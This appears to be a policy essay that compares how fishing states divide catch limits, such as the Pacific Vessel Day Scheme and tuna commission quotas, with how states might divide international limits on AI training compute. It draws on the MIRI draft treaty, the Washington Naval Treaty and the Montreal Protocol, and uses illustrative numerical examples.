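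Each party can still gain by secretly selling more days than its limit allows. In a hypothetical case, 44,000 days sell for $11,000 each, and every extra 1,000 days lower the price by $250. A party that has 5,000 days and sells 1,000 more raises its income from $55 million to $64.5 million, while the others lose $9.75 million between them. The same incentive to leave an agreement also weakens fisheries commissions. In the scheme's early years the parties did exceed their limits, partly because boat owners could claim that a day at sea was not a fishing day. Satellite tracking makes such cheating easier to detect than a false catch report, because a boat's position is much harder to hide than its catch.

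Limits on fishing days become less effective as technology improves, because boats catch more fish per day, a problem known as effort creep. Many purse seiners set out floating objects that attract tuna, with buoys that estimate the amount of fish below and report it by satellite. Captains can then steam straight to a school instead of searching for one.

If a day yields 30 tonnes, 44,000 days yield 1.32 million tonnes. If the catch per day then rises by 2 per cent a year, the same number of days yields 1.61 million tonnes after ten years. To keep the catch where it was, the parties would have to reduce the days each year. After *t* years of growth at a rate *g*, the right number is

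44,000 / (1 + *g*)^*t*

which is about 36,100 days after ten years at 2 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, and scientists find the real one hard to measure, because a larger catch per day can also mean that there are more fish.

The scheme may even speed up the creep, because an owner who pays $11,000 for a day wants to catch as many fish as possible in it. If better buoys add one tonne a day and a tonne sells for $1,400, they bring in an extra $350,000 over 250 days. Under a quota in tonnes, the same buoys could save fuel but could not increase the catch. The parties correct for boat length. A boat over 80 metres long uses one and a half days of its allowance for each day it fishes, and a boat under 50 metres uses half a day. This does not correct for electronics, which can differ greatly between boats of the same length.

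Like the Indian Ocean commission, WCPFC has a management procedure for skipjack, which should correct for some of this by adjusting the limits to the state of the stock. But in December 2025 the members postponed the procedure's next run from 2026 to 2027, according to WCPFC's *Provisional Meeting Outcomes and Attachments* (2025). They also extended the existing rules for skipjack, yellowfin and bigeye by a year.

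The scheme has made the islands richer without requiring them to own large fleets, but it has made some of them depend heavily on one source of income. Fishing fees provide most of the Kiribati government's revenue, which would be seriously threatened if a warming ocean moved the tuna into the high seas.

High-seas fishing already limits what the islands can charge. To reduce this problem, the parties required purse seiners, as a condition of their licences, to stay out of certain pockets of high seas between the EEZs, so a fleet that wanted the best grounds had to give up free fishing in those pockets. The parties have also tried to sell days to longliners, with less success, because longliners can do more of their fishing outside the EEZs. Since the sellers and the design are much the same in both cases, the difference suggests that control over the fishing grounds matters more than the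 use of days.

### Albacore in the South Pacific

In February 2026 Quentin Hanich, who chairs the Indian Ocean committee, encouraged its members by telling them that WCPFC, the Pacific commission, had recently shown how commitment and compromise could lead to agreement on "an allocation scheme", according to IOTC's report of the meeting. He did not name the stock. The closest match is South Pacific albacore, but the commission had agreed mainly on how to set the total catch.

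The WCPFC adopted a management procedure for albacore in Manila in December 2025. Members left the implementing rules to 2026 and adopted terms of reference for a workshop on allocation. The journalist Carver reported that they reached the deal only in the final hours, after failing in 2024 and holding two extra meetings in 2025. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025), an American body, estimated that the procedure could reduce catches by 10 to 12 per cent from recent years, to about 56,000 tonnes. It expected the cut to ease a glut and help small island fleets.

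The agreement on shares was separate and had fewer parties. In July 2025, members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), which includes the Nauru parties, agreed on a zone-based framework after nearly two decades of talks, according to FFA's *South Pacific Albacore Management Procedure adopted at WCPFC22* (2025). Under such a framework, a coastal state receives a limit for its EEZ and decides who may fish there. The agreement binds the island states that signed it, but not China or any other distant-water member of WCPFC.

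The islands then asked the whole commission to divide the albacore total between EEZs and the high seas, according to Scoop's *FFA Members Set Unified Position For Upcoming WCPFC*. The commission did not do so in Manila. Ligaiula reported that China had wanted a higher catch limit but accepted the procedure, and asked that historical catch be "a key factor" when members divided the fish.

A year later they had a total limit but had not agreed how to divide it. PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026) gives the annual limit for 2027 to 2029, which applies south of 10 degrees South, except in the EEZs of Tokelau and Tuvalu. All the coastal states supported zones at a workshop in June. Participants at a second workshop in October could not agree on proportions and recommended more work on a phased approach, probably with limits by zone and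 by flag. The secretariat expected catch history to count for more on the high seas than in the EEZs.

If the EEZs got half of the total, they would have 28,048 tonnes, and each additional ten percentage points would move 5,610 tonnes to them from the high seas.

Hanich's example therefore supports a narrower lesson than he drew, which is that members can agree on a formula for the total while they still disagree about shares. The Indian Ocean commission has done this for bigeye. A management procedure produced a total allowable catch of 80,583 tonnes for 2024 and 2025, and the commission adopted national limits along with it.

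### What the successes share

Atlantic yellowfin is the best check on these explanations, because the commission that agreed on bigeye has repeatedly failed to divide yellowfin, though many of the same fleets catch both species. The yellowfin TAC has stayed at 110,000 tonnes while catches exceeded it year after year. In May 2026, members considered a proposal to give 65 per cent to one group, 25 per cent to a second and 10 per cent to a third (ICCAT 2026). Some thought the three-year reference period too short, and eight Latin American and Caribbean members proposed raising the TAC by 18 per cent, to 130,000 tonnes. In November the commission again failed to agree on a division. Bylett quotes the European industry's complaint that nobody circulated a common negotiating text until the eve of the meeting's last day.

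A growing total probably helped with bigeye, since members had extra fish to offer. But growth alone is not enough. The states around the northeast Atlantic still did not agree on mackerel shares even though scientists doubled the recommended catch for 2027. Unlike yellowfin, bigeye also had a table of national quotas, and an increase is much easier to divide when it can be added to existing quotas.

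The number of parties explains less than game theory would suggest. Japan, Korea and Taiwan adjusted their bluefin quotas, and the nine sellers of fishing days have kept their arrangement for almost two decades. But the seven mackerel parties have failed to agree on a division, while ICCAT, with about 60 members, divided the bigeye quota. ICCAT succeeded partly by giving individual quotas to only 13 members and putting the rest in a single group.

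Money can make up for an unequal division of fish. The Vessel Day Scheme is the clearest case, because under it a country without a single purse seiner can earn millions from tuna. But fleets pay only because they need the islands' permission. Where boats can fish without it, as longliners can on the high seas, the price of access falls and countries go back to arguing about catch history. Legal control of access therefore looks like the most important condition for this kind of success. It is also the hardest to copy, because the Nauru parties got theirs from the location of the tuna and the law of the sea. Commissions without that control have had to rely on growth, temporary quotas and small transfers, which have produced agreements but moved the shares only a little.

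## Which limits on AI training compute would have to be divided among states

Most proposals that set a numerical limit on AI training compute cap the size of a single training run. Such a cap is the same for everyone, like a minimum mesh size in fishing (the smallest holes a net may have), so it gives no country a share. States would need shares if they limited their combined training compute, the number of chips each state holds, or the number of chips factories may make. They would also need shares if they built a joint computing centre.

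So far these limits exist mainly in researchers' drafts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. The agenda for American and Chinese officials preparing to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026 covered safety protocols, testing standards and a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither report mentions a limit on compute.

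### The same limit for every training run

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with what they called a "global compute cap". The cap applied to individual AI systems, not to the world's total compute. The treaty would have banned systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, regulated those above 10^21, and required states to review the ban's threshold every year.

Later proposals have kept this form but set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a number. One ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousand times higher than the lowest. Some proposals also limit processing speed, measured in operations per second. The comparison lists no national shares.

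A per-run threshold does not limit how many training runs a country may carry out. Under favourable assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so it could complete about 3,100 runs a year just below that threshold. A country with 1,000 of these chips could complete about 31. Both would comply, just as a fishing fleet can use legal nets and still deplete the stock.

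### The draft by Scher and colleagues

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction if companies keep building it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want states to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their main limits are:

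| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved techniques only, with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

To enforce these limits, states would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each state would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility or start monitoring it in place. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so training a banned model on an unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

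The United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council that runs the agreement. The council could add others, but every member would have a veto. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, and other states could only recommend changes. In the Indian Ocean commission, by contrast, every member has one vote. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no AI agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly.

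The other states would get access to chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but would normally refuse countries outside the agreement both chips and the machines for making them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over its large clusters or make them unusable.

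The draft sets no national quotas, but parts of it could lead to arguments about shares. For instance, the offer of computing time gives no amounts, so if 40 countries wanted time on clusters that could serve ten, somebody would have to choose between them or ration the time. The two inspectors could also favour some countries' projects when approving medium-sized runs, and the council could do the same when granting exceptions to the ban.

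### What happens to models that already exist

An equal limit on new training can still favour countries whose companies have already trained larger models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft would let owners keep running these models, but nobody could train a new one of that size without an exception. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, also permits running existing systems, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

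Suppose country A has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and country B is about to start its first large run. An agreement then bans both countries from using more than 10^24 FLOP in a training run. B can use at most a hundredth of the compute A used, while A can keep selling access to its existing model.

Better methods could narrow the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, B could match A's model with 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. But the draft also restricts the research that produces these improvements, because otherwise the limit would soon stop working. If those restrictions succeeded, A's advantage would last much longer.

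Two things reduce this advantage. The first is that developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many large models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Two models that are free to download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues. B could use one of these instead of training its own, although the weights of the best models are often not public.

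The leading country, unlike a follower, also gives up the chance for its companies to stay ahead by training ever larger models. The conference version acknowledges that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" for this reason. A uniform threshold protects the lead a country has already built but prevents it from extending that lead. Which effect matters more depends on how long the agreement lasts and how useful the old models remain.

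Whether a limit has to be divided also depends on when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference as well as training. *The Closing Window* expects that they would then need to monitor even small clusters. One way to control inference would be to limit how many chips each country has, which would require setting each country's share. If states wait too long, a rule that doesn't require shares may no longer be enough.

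### Limits that would need shares

| Limit | What states would have to divide |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of a training run | Nothing |
| Ceiling on all parties' training in a year | Operations (FLOP) |
| Ceiling on the chips in use | Chips, adjusted for their power |
| Limit on chip production | Orders for factories and the new chips |
| Joint computing centre | Costs, votes, machine time and access to the models |

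A ceiling on total training compute is the closest equivalent to a total allowable catch. If the parties agreed on 10^28 FLOP a year, a country with a 15 per cent share could use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It could use that for one large run or many small ones, unless the agreement also had a per-run threshold.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to requiring a division in its article on chip factories. The executive council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. Production should cover the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The article doesn't specify who gets the new chips.

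Replacing old chips would by itself preserve the current distribution. Suppose three countries have 7.5 million, 1.5 million and 1 million chips, and a fifth of each country's chips wear out each year. If the council allows factories to make 2.5 million new ones, 2 million go to replacements, and the largest owner gets 1.5 million of those. Only the other 500,000 are open to negotiation. Even if the third country got them all, its share of the world's chips would rise from 10 to just over 14 per cent.

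A limit on chip production would affect factories too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so at present there is little production to divide between countries. That could change if China builds its own supply. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to do so, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A production limit based on past output would give China's factories very little.

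Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together. Machine time at a joint computing centre would be awkward to share. A country with 5 per cent of the time would have the machines for about 18 days a year, enough for a run only a twentieth as large as one that used them all year. Members would probably care more about votes on what to train and about access to the finished model.

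Belfield also proposes a treaty under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. The treaty would need no quotas, because any country that met the standard could buy them. But it would not guarantee any country a particular number of chips, and the richest buyers could still get most of them when supply was short.

States could also leave the division to companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in which companies trade permits to use compute, and argues mathematically that rational companies would use fewer operations under it. A government can run such a market at home without other countries' agreement. If several governments share one cap, they have to decide which country's companies receive the first permits. Giving them out by past use would again be grandfathering, as it was with fishing fleets.

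A limited search found no 2026 proposals that give each country an explicit share of compute. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the United States issued in January 2025 without negotiating shares with the countries affected. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other rivals were largely shut out. Most countries, including ones as different in size as India and Iceland, were in the middle tier, where each had the same basic ceiling of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with ways to obtain more.

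This division was not based on past use, and the ceilings were equal regardless of population or plans. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticised the assumption that middle-tier countries needed less compute, and named Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia among those whose AI plans depended on getting more. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed several replacements, including separate deals in which the United States would use chips as leverage.

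According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American government later drafted another rule, which based the level of review on how much compute a buyer wanted, but dropped that too. The commentary describes American export policy as the start of a global allocation of AI resources centred on the United States. Countries that can't buy enough chips may well see it that way, even if no treaty ever sets their share.

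### Three ways to measure past use

To divide a ceiling on total training compute according to past use, states would first need an equivalent of catch history. They could count the chips installed in each country, the electrical power available to its data centres, or the operations its developers had used for training.

Chips are probably the easiest to count in a treaty with inspections. Some are much faster than others, so Scher and colleagues convert them into H100-equivalents based on how many operations they can perform per second. Their draft would require each state to submit a register of its larger clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register is meant for monitoring, but negotiators could also use it to calculate shares. Under the draft, old and broken chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

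Power use is easier to check from outside. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, and large data centres have substations and heat signatures that satellites can detect. But the amount of computing a megawatt can support varies widely with the chips used. Measuring power would help countries with inefficient chips, because they need more electricity for the same work.

Operations used for training are most like tonnes of fish caught, but they are the hardest to verify afterward. The same chips can train a model and, later the same day, answer customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the technology for metering compute on the chip and proving what a company trained is not yet good enough for regulators. Shares based on past training would therefore depend heavily on companies' own records.

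A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Countries X and Y each have data centres with 1,000 megawatts of power. X's chips perform twice as many operations per watt as Y's, but X uses 20 per cent of its capacity for training, while Y uses 60 per cent.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 50% | 50% |
| Chip capacity | 67% | 33% |
| Operations used for training | 40% | 60% |

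Y has a good argument for the last measure if the treaty limits training. X can reply that it could start training on the rest of its chips tomorrow, and that a rule based on past training would penalize it for using them for something else. Counting operations would also encourage countries to run pointless training jobs before the shares were fixed, much as boats may fish at a loss to build up a catch history.

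### Whose compute it is

A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company that rents its chips to a Chinese developer. The compute used could count towards the share of Malaysia as the host, America as the company's home, or China as the customer's home. The Indian Ocean dispute over foreign ships fishing in a coastal state's waters is similar, but a rented cluster adds a third claimant, and the customer can change within hours.

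Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Country A hosts 60, all of which its own companies own and use. Country C hosts 10, which its own companies also own and use. Country M hosts the other 30, of which A's companies own 25 and M's companies own 5. Customers from C rent 20 of the units in M, and customers from A and M use 5 each.

| Compute credited to | A | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 60 | 30 | 10 |
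| Company's home state | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Customer's home state | 65 | 5 | 30 |

Each country does best under a different rule. M can say that it supplied the land, electricity and cooling, and that it has legal control over the site. A can point to its companies' investment. C can argue that its developers did the training, and that the limit is meant to apply to training rather than buildings.

A government may also want one rule for calculating its quota and another for checking whether it has stayed within it. C would like its 20 rented units to count as its own past use, because they triple its claim. Once it had a quota, it would rather have the rented units count against M's quota. Using the same rule for both purposes would at least remove the advantage of switching.

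The draft by Scher and colleagues makes states responsible for the chips in their jurisdiction and for any training by people or companies there, which mostly supports crediting the host state. Holding the host responsible makes sense for inspections, since it can admit inspectors or cut off the electricity, but that doesn't settle which states deserve a share.

American export rules increasingly depend on who the customer is. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that rules issued on 16 November 2026 are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States. American suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that offer Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. According to Voice of America's Ukrainian service (2026), the threshold is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips,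 and data centres must check whether Chinese state enterprises own or control their customers, even indirectly.

These trade restrictions treat compute in a third country as a Chinese capability when a Chinese company uses it, though they don't give China a quota or establish a principle for sharing one. If the United States took the same view in talks on a global ceiling, it would strengthen China's claim based on past use and weaken Malaysia's. China objected strongly to the rules and threatened countermeasures, but their method of counting might help it in such talks.

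### How much each country has

Public figures are too incomplete to base national quotas on. The best-known count by country comes from a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. In March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and it is now more than a year and a half old.

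It also counted machines by location, so it can't show who owned them or rented time on them. Companies and governments may reveal some clusters and keep others secret, so the missing machines could be distributed quite differently from the known ones. With 15 per cent coverage, a country with three quarters of the known compute might have more or less than half of the total.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by 2025. If past use determined China's share, declaring these chips would increase its claim but also reveal how many it had obtained despite American export controls.

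More recent comparisons may not fill these gaps. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares seven countries, including the United States, China and India, but reports documented facilities and commitments rather than national totals. It distinguishes public supercomputers from private training clusters because they provide different kinds of access. A government could have a powerful public supercomputer and still control little of the compute that companies use to train large models.

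### The base year

Even with perfect figures, states would still argue about which year to use. Catches of a fish stock can change a lot in a few years, but training compute has grown far faster. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as many operations to train as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier.

Suppose three parties start with 75, 15 and 10 units of compute, which resembles the known distribution in 2025. The second party triples its compute every year while the other two double theirs. These growth rates are invented.

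| Year | First party | Second party | Third party | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15% |
| 1 | 150 | 45 | 20 | 21% |
| 2 | 300 | 135 | 40 | 28% |
| 3 | 600 | 405 | 80 | 37% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,215 | 160 | 47% |

After *t* years, the second party's share is

15 × 3^*t* / (15 × 3^*t* + 85 × 2^*t*)

The second party's share almost doubles in two years, and after four years it has slightly more compute than the first party. The third party's share falls from 10 to about 6 per cent, even though its compute doubles every year.

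A longer reference period reduces this problem in fisheries, but it works less well when the totals grow so quickly. If the parties add up their compute for years 0 to 2, the second party gets 25 per cent, because year 2 accounts for 60 per cent of the period's compute. If they average the three yearly percentages instead, each year counts equally and the second party gets 21 per cent. The choice of method therefore changes its share by more than three percentage points.

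Suppose they agree in year 2 to freeze the total at 475 units. If year 2 is the base, every party keeps what it has. If year 0 is the base, the second party's quota is about 71 units, so it has to cut its compute by 47 per cent. The first party's quota is 356 units, which lets it increase its compute by 19 per cent even though the total is frozen.

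## What the fisheries record predicts for dividing a compute limit

States have never negotiated national shares of a limit on training compute, so the fisheries record can only support forecasts. The five forecasts in the table assume that states have accepted a limit and are bargaining over how to divide it. The cut-off points are arbitrary, but without them almost any outcome could be counted as confirming a forecast. The last column rates only the evidence from fisheries.

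| Forecast | What would prove it wrong | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Some large party builds up compute faster once it expects past use to count | No party exceeds its earlier growth trend before the base period ends | Moderate |
| States with little compute propose shares by need, population or a right to develop | Most of them accept past use as the only basis | Strong |
| The ceiling ends up higher than advisers proposed before the bargaining | The adopted ceiling is no higher | Fairly strong |
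| "Temporary" shares last | Ten years on, the largest party's share has changed by more than a fifth | Strong |
| A state that dislikes its share opts out or openly exceeds it within five years | Every party stays in and complies | Strong where leaving is cheap |

### Building up before the base date

Lawson and Smith (2023), in *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catches*, studied seven catch limits on Atlantic tuna and swordfish. They compared each stock with a weighted mix of stocks without limits, chosen to match its history before the limit began. For fishing pressure, five of these comparisons were good enough to use. Fishing pressure on eastern bluefin tuna rose above the comparison about five years before the 1999 limit, as one would expect if fleets were building up catch history. But fleets seem to have cut back on South Atlantic albacore before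 its limit began.

Lawson and Smith can't tell whether fleets fished harder because they expected a limit or the commission set a limit because fleets were fishing harder. They cite a clearer case in the Pacific, where fishing rose by 130 per cent in an area about a year before it became a marine reserve. But those boats were probably taking fish while they still could, since a reserve gives nobody a quota.

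Refrigerants provide closer evidence. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in air conditioners, warm the climate. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, caps them, and China's cap depends partly on its average use from 2020 to 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) says that some Chinese producers sped up construction of HFC plants to be ready for those years and compete for larger quotas. In 2019 the industry added capacity to make 80,000 tonnes a year of one HFC, R32.

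This account of the companies' motives comes from a trade magazine, and the companies were competing with each other for quota inside China. The government also limited the rush. According to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*, it froze new capacity for five HFCs in January 2022, two years before it had to, although companies with approved plants could still expand.

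A state has even more reason to stock up on chips than to build up catch history. Extra chips are useful whatever happens in the talks, while a boat that fishes at a loss gains only a claim to quota and leaves fewer fish for later. But chips are expensive and soon go out of date, and factories can make only so many. The forecast will be hard to test because compute is already growing so fast. Observers would need to look for growth above the earlier trend, or for odd behaviour such as developers repeating old training runs shortly before a count.

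### Claims from states with little compute

Many governments outside the United States and China already ask for better access to compute. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi argued that the global South lacked computing power, talent, data and money. That April, African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. India made "democratizing AI resources" one of seven themes for the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

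Rich countries complain too. In January 2025, two European commissioners objected to the American AI Diffusion Framework because it restricted chip sales to some EU members. All these governments wanted chips or money to buy them. None was asking for a share of a compute limit, but they could easily use the same arguments to claim one.

In fisheries, such claims have won less than their supporters wanted. Seto, Galland and colleagues (2020), in *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries*, compared all five tuna commissions and found that past catch still largely determined shares, even where members had adopted principles of equity. In the Indian Ocean talks of 2019, the European Union proposed to divide 85 per cent of the quota by historical catch. The coastal states' own proposal still used historical catch for 50 per cent. (It credited them with everything that foreign boats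 had caught in their waters, which made catch history much more attractive to them.)

The table applies the same two weightings to compute, with population as the other criterion. It uses the distribution of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and rounded shares of the world's population.

| Basis for shares | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use only | 75% | 15% | 10% |
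| 85% past use, 15% population | 64.35% | 15.3% | 20.35% |
| Half past use, half population | 39.5% | 16% | 44.5% |
| Population only | 4% | 17% | 79% |

Dividing the limit by population would hardly change China's share, because China has about the same share of the known compute as of the world's population. China could therefore support the claims of poorer countries while giving up almost nothing, and nearly everything they gained would come from the United States. The compute figures are rough, but the United States would probably be the party most opposed to dividing by population.

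### Stretched totals, lasting shares and opting out

Eastern bluefin tuna is one of the worst cases of a catch limit set too high. When the limit began in 1999, scientists had recommended cutting the catch by 35 per cent. Lawson and Smith report that the commission set the limit above the scientists' advice every year until 2010, and that fleets sometimes reported catching twice the limit.

A higher total doesn't always mean more fishing, though. The southern bluefin commission planned to raise its official total to include newcomers such as Korea and Taiwan, but Seto and colleagues point out that these fleets were already catching the fish. The increase would have counted existing catches. A fair test of the third forecast would therefore compare the adopted ceiling with advice that already covers every party's use.

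Negotiators could probably raise a compute ceiling more easily than a catch limit. Fisheries scientists can at least estimate the maximum sustainable yield, and anyone can check a total against it. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much training the world can safely do. The four numerical bans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* differ by a factor of a thousand, so it would be hard to show that an extra 10 per cent for one more country had pushed the total past a safe level.

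The fourth forecast has strong support. Under the western Pacific's rules for tropical tuna, for instance, limits "do not confer the allocation of rights", yet Seto and colleagues treat them as allocations because the limits determine what each country may take. Old shares may come under more strain with compute than with fishing, because a country's stock of chips can double in a year and a fishing fleet rarely does. If the country's share of the ceiling stays the same, it will soon have many chips that it may not use for training.

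That would give it a reason to leave. India and Russia could object to their fish quotas because they had boats and somewhere to fish. A country that depends on imported chips would gain much less by leaving an agreement if the members then stopped selling to it. The fifth forecast therefore applies mainly to states that can make their own chips or already own a lot of them.

### Where compute differs from fish

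Latecomers to compute have nothing like the exclusive economic zone to support their claims. Somalia can base a claim to tuna on its sovereign rights at sea, but no treaty gives it rights to chips made in Taiwan. It could cite the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, but the declaration is not binding and the United States voted against it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model, since it recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for countries that give up nuclear weapons. A compute treaty would only include a similar promise if its founders chose to make one.

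The places that supply the chip industry have something like an EEZ. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC in Taiwan needs to print the most advanced chips, and that Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory those chips use. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold these supplies much as the Pacific islands withhold access to their fishing grounds. They may be less free than the islands to bargain this way, because all three rely on the United States for security.

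This narrow supply chain makes outsiders easier to exclude, because very few countries could make an advanced chip, far fewer than can build or buy a fishing boat. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, other countries would find it virtually impossible to produce the best AI hardware. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. But if either the United States or China stayed outside the agreement, it could eventually supply all the other countries outside it.

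A deal between the United States and China could be enough at first, since two parties can sustain cooperation more easily than three. But Scher and colleagues doubt that it would last without worldwide enforcement, because the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the two countries chose a ceiling on total compute, they would also have to agree on how to divide it, and China might demand an equal share even if past use suggested a ratio of five to one.

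A single breach could also do far more harm. When one fleet overfishes, the damage depends on how much it catches, and the others can adjust the following year. The MIRI team argues that one reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint if it built a superintelligence that nobody could control. Suppose ten countries stay outside an agreement and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one in ten years is

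1 − 0.99^100

or about 63 per cent. With three outsiders it is 26 per cent. This gives a holdout with many chips a lot of bargaining power, but it also gives members a reason to impose penalties that nobody would consider over tuna. Governments that see AI mainly as a matter of trade or military balance might tolerate small breaches, much as fishing states do.

Better algorithms create a further problem, like effort creep in fishing but much faster. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed allowance could do after *t* years what would have taken 3^*t* times as much compute at the start. A state with a tenth of the ceiling would need a little over two years before it could train a model that had originally required the whole ceiling. To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the total by two thirds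 every year or restrict research on algorithms. The cuts could leave each state's percentage unchanged, but each one would give dissatisfied states another chance to reopen the percentages.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Fishing states have mostly failed to make their limits hold, but other rivals have done better. In February 1922, five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited their total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

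| Party | Limit in tons | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The ratios for the three largest navies roughly followed their existing fleets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, counted unfinished ships by how complete they were. He surprised most delegates by announcing his plan on the opening day of the conference in November 1921, so no country had time to build ships just to improve its ratio. The three had been building quickly before then, but they were racing each other and did not expect a quota.

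Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. It accepted 60 after the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer close to home. A concession elsewhere can make up for a small share, as access to fishing grounds did in the 2025 mackerel deal.

The negotiators also raised the total. Hughes had proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. When Japan refused to scrap a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, the other two kept or built extra ships in return, and all three limits rose by 5 per cent, which left the ratios unchanged.

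The treaty ended a battleship race and held for more than a decade. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of capital ships and built very few new ones until the limits expired. But the treaty limited each cruiser only to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, with no limit on numbers, and the navies were soon building many cruisers of exactly that size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan had to agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept totals.

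Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had demanded the same upper limit for all the major navies, which the United States and Britain refused. Its low ratio had angered many Japanese naval officers from the beginning, but that was only part of why it left. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931, left the League of Nations in 1933 and moved away from cooperation in general.

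The treaty therefore fits the forecasts about stretched totals, lasting shares and opting out, though Japan took much longer than five years to leave. It also shows that grandfathered shares can limit an arms race for about 15 years. That might be long enough for a compute agreement meant to allow time for safety research, but not if the research takes decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

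### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of gases that destroy the ozone layer. It also based national limits on past use, and in 2009 it became the first treaty ratified by every country, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, an explainer from NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. In computer models, ozone depletion would have at least doubled between 1990 and 2010 without the treaty.

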